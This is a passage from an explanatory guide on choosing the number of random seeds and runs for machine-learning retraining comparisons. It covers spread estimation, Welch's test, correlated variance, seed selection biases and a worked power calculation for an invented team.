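Small pilots also tend to underestimate the spread. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a guide for reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) calculated that the estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. If it is 40% too low, a researcher using a one-sided test to look for an effect 0.9 times the true spread would choose 7 runs per condition when 17 are necessary.

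Borrowing a spread from another experiment avoids the small pilot but can be just as misleading, because the spread depends on the conditions. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this with 3,400 small recurrent networks. They trained 50 per condition on tasks such as remembering a signal or tracking a position, and stopped each network at about the same training loss. They then compared how the networks' internal activity changed over time, their weights (after finding the best reordering of the neurons), and their errors on longer sequences than in training, such as trials of twice the length. The table shows how each change affected the differences between seeds:

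| Change | Internal activity | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

*Feature learning* means that a network changes its features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues think that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so the networks' activity becomes more alike. But harder tasks also require more feature learning, which moves each network's weights further from their random start and from the other networks' weights. Stronger feature learning made the networks overfit the training sequences, which may explain why their behaviour on longer sequences varied more.

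The result for larger networks holds only when the strength of feature learning is kept constant. In ordinary training, wider networks often do less feature learning, which can increase the differences in their activity. Researchers therefore can't assume that a bigger model needs fewer seeds.

Many retraining contrasts change one of these factors, so the two conditions may have different spreads, as in the grammar experiments. *Welch's t-test* allows for unequal spreads. If one condition has twice the spread of the other, it should get about twice as many runs.

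The number of seeds needed also depends on the amount of training data. In the speech experiments, detecting a difference of 0.5 in one measure of inequality between ethnic groups took five seeds with 460 hours of training speech, but only one with 960 hours. For a similar measure on accents, it took 94 seeds with 460 hours. Ginjala and colleagues stress that these numbers, which are based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that researchers should estimate the requirement for their own setting.

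### Published advice on seed counts

Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running task and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both sets came from the same algorithm. They then repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5%, and a bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time. Like the Multi-Bootstrap, the bootstrap test understates the variation when there are few seeds.

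"How Many Random Seeds?" recommends at least 20 pilot runs, Welch's test, a significance level stricter than 5%, and more runs than the power calculation suggests. Its example shows why the extra runs are wise. A pilot with five seeds gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905 for two algorithms, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The paper calculates that ten seeds would give 81% power, and the experiment with ten seeds found a significant difference. But that calculation is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need about 13 seeds.

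The example also uses the difference measured in the pilot as the effect to detect. That difference is noisy, and if the pilot happens to exaggerate it, the plan will include too few runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives better advice for paired comparisons, which is to estimate the spread of the paired difference from about ten pilot seeds, then plan enough runs to detect the smallest improvement that would matter.

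Changing only the initial weights may not be enough. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation in five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most, and initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. If k runs share an arbitrary choice, such as one split of the data, their scores are correlated. With variance V and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

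V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. In the best of the five tasks, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was about as informative as two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) worked much better. 100 of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the researchers also repeated the hyperparameter search for each run.

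How much of the training to vary depends on the claim. A team can keep the pretrained model fixed if its claim is only about that model, as with the fine-tunes of GPT-4o.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose calling one method better than another only if it wins at least 75% of comparisons between single runs and the data rule out a 50% chance of winning. If scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a 75% win rate corresponds to an effect of 0.95 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes just under 20 runs per condition. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. The proposed test reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

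Using information that training already produces takes less compute. If a run's loss early in training predicts its final score, subtracting the predictable part leaves less noise. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested this on 450 image classifiers. With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 2% to 9%. With ten runs, it widened the interval in all nine, because ten runs are too few to estimate the relationship reliably. Searching the logs for the best predictor often gave worse results. Even the 9% narrowing saves only about 17% of the runs, and it requires 50 runs per model.

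### Removing a single training example

*Training-data attribution* estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain without one example and compare the results, but the effect is usually much smaller than the variation between seeds. If removing an example changes a score by one hundredth of the seed spread, the formula gives about 157,000 runs per condition. Reusing the seed helps little, because removing even one example changes the batches.

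One way to reduce the number of runs is to leave out a random half of the data in each. Every run then counts towards the comparison for every example, either with it or without it, so no example needs a separate experiment. Jordan cites several studies that vary the training data at random over many runs. Even with this design, detecting such a small effect would take more than 157,000 runs on each side of the comparison, because the other missing examples add variation of their own.

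Removing similar examples together works better. If 100 examples each have an effect of one hundredth of a spread and the effects add up, removing all of them changes the score by a full spread, and 16 runs per condition are enough. The experiment then measures only their combined effect. Groups can have large effects, as the 500 replaced sentences did in the grammar experiments.

### Choosing seeds after seeing the results

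Reporting the best of several seeds creates a false advantage. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A property that appears in only 20% of runs will appear in at least one of ten about 89% of the time. Jordan cites Picard's finding that two seeds for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier can differ by 1.3 points of accuracy, while the two best published methods were usually less than a point apart.

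Keeping the best of several runs can make sense when the goal is a good model. Jordan points to work by Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT-Large many times and kept the run that did best on validation data. His own results support this for BERT-Large, whose runs really differ in quality. But for BERT-Base, the top 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. If a retraining contrast keeps the best of ten runs, that selection becomes part of the procedure, so both conditions need it and each repetition takes ten runs.

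Choosing the most extreme runs after seeing the results also invalidates the usual significance tests. The best and worst of six runs of the same procedure differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Ginjala and colleagues compared the two most different of their six seeds, but they presented the gap only as an indication of size and ran their test on all the runs in their grid.

Leaving out failed runs is another form of selection. The study of orthogonality constraints reports that one setting has two seeds instead of three because the third diverged. If a change to training makes divergence more common, averaging only the runs that didn't diverge hides that effect.

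Adding seeds until the difference becomes significant is just as misleading. If researchers test the data five times at evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or using a test designed for repeated testing.

### When only one run is affordable

According to the study of orthogonality constraints, repeated seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons of its size, with models of up to about three billion weights. Without repeated seeds, a claim about the effect of a change needs an estimate of the variation between seeds from another source.

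If the spread is known, two single runs have to differ by more than 2.77 spreads (1.96 × √2) for the difference to be significant. On this basis, Ginjala and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences below 0.30 in their main measure of inequality. But power is low with one run per condition, and the true effect has to be about four spreads to be detected 80% of the time.

Researchers often estimate the spread between seeds from smaller models. *ReScraper* measured it only at its smallest model size, which it describes as common practice. This is better than no estimate, but it assumes the spread is similar in larger models, and the recurrent networks show how easily it can change. Jordan's formula for calibrated runs gives a minimum for the spread from a single run, but it covers only test-set noise.

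Sometimes several unchanged runs already exist, but the changed run takes so much compute that it is done only once. To stand out from seed variation, its result must differ from the unchanged runs' average by about 3.0 of their standard deviations if there are five unchanged runs, or 2.4 if there are ten. These thresholds assume that results are normally distributed and that a change with no effect leaves their spread the same. BERT's jump to 100% on the HANS pairs where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails is well past either threshold, about six standard deviations above the average of the 100 ordinary fine-tunes.

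Another option is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trains language models on artificial data before ordinary text. It mostly reports single runs but uses three seeds for the configuration that matters most to its conclusions. The gains on two standard language tests remained large with every seed. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone who ran only one seed could have concluded that the artificial data helped or that it hurt.

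### One contrast from pilot to decision

The invented team introduced earlier suspects that a kind of training text makes models repeat spelling mistakes. It plans to fine-tune one pretrained model with and without the text, so its conclusion will apply only to that model. It will measure the share of mistakes repeated on 1,000 fixed questions at the final training step. The team considers 0.1 the smallest average effect that would matter.

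The team starts with ten pilot runs per condition. One member calculates the spreads without comparing the averages, so the pilot runs can count towards the final total with little effect on the error rate. The spread is 0.08 without the text and 0.12 with it. Neither set of scores splits into clusters, but a result that occurs in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten. Runs with the same seed number show no clear correlation across conditions, so the team treats the conditions as unpaired. With an average score near 0.3, test-set noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.014 and accounts for about 2% of the variance, so adding questions would help little.

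When the spreads differ, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (0.08² + 0.12²)/0.1² = 16.3,

or about 18 with a t-test. The pilot may have underestimated the spread, and the true variance could easily be 40% higher, so the team settles on 24 runs per condition. Before training the other 28 models, it writes down that it will use Welch's test at the 5% level, include every run, and report the interval whatever the result. If the scores turn out to form two clusters, it will instead compare the shares of runs above a cut-off that it has already chosen.

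The 24 runs without the text average 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the 24 with it average 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The difference of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.029, a p-value of about 0.003 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15. The team concludes that the text makes fine-tunes of this model repeat more mistakes on average, but it can't tell whether the effect reaches 0.1. If the difference had been 0.02, the interval would have run from −0.04 to 0.08, and the team could have ruled out an average effect of 0.1 but not every smaller one.
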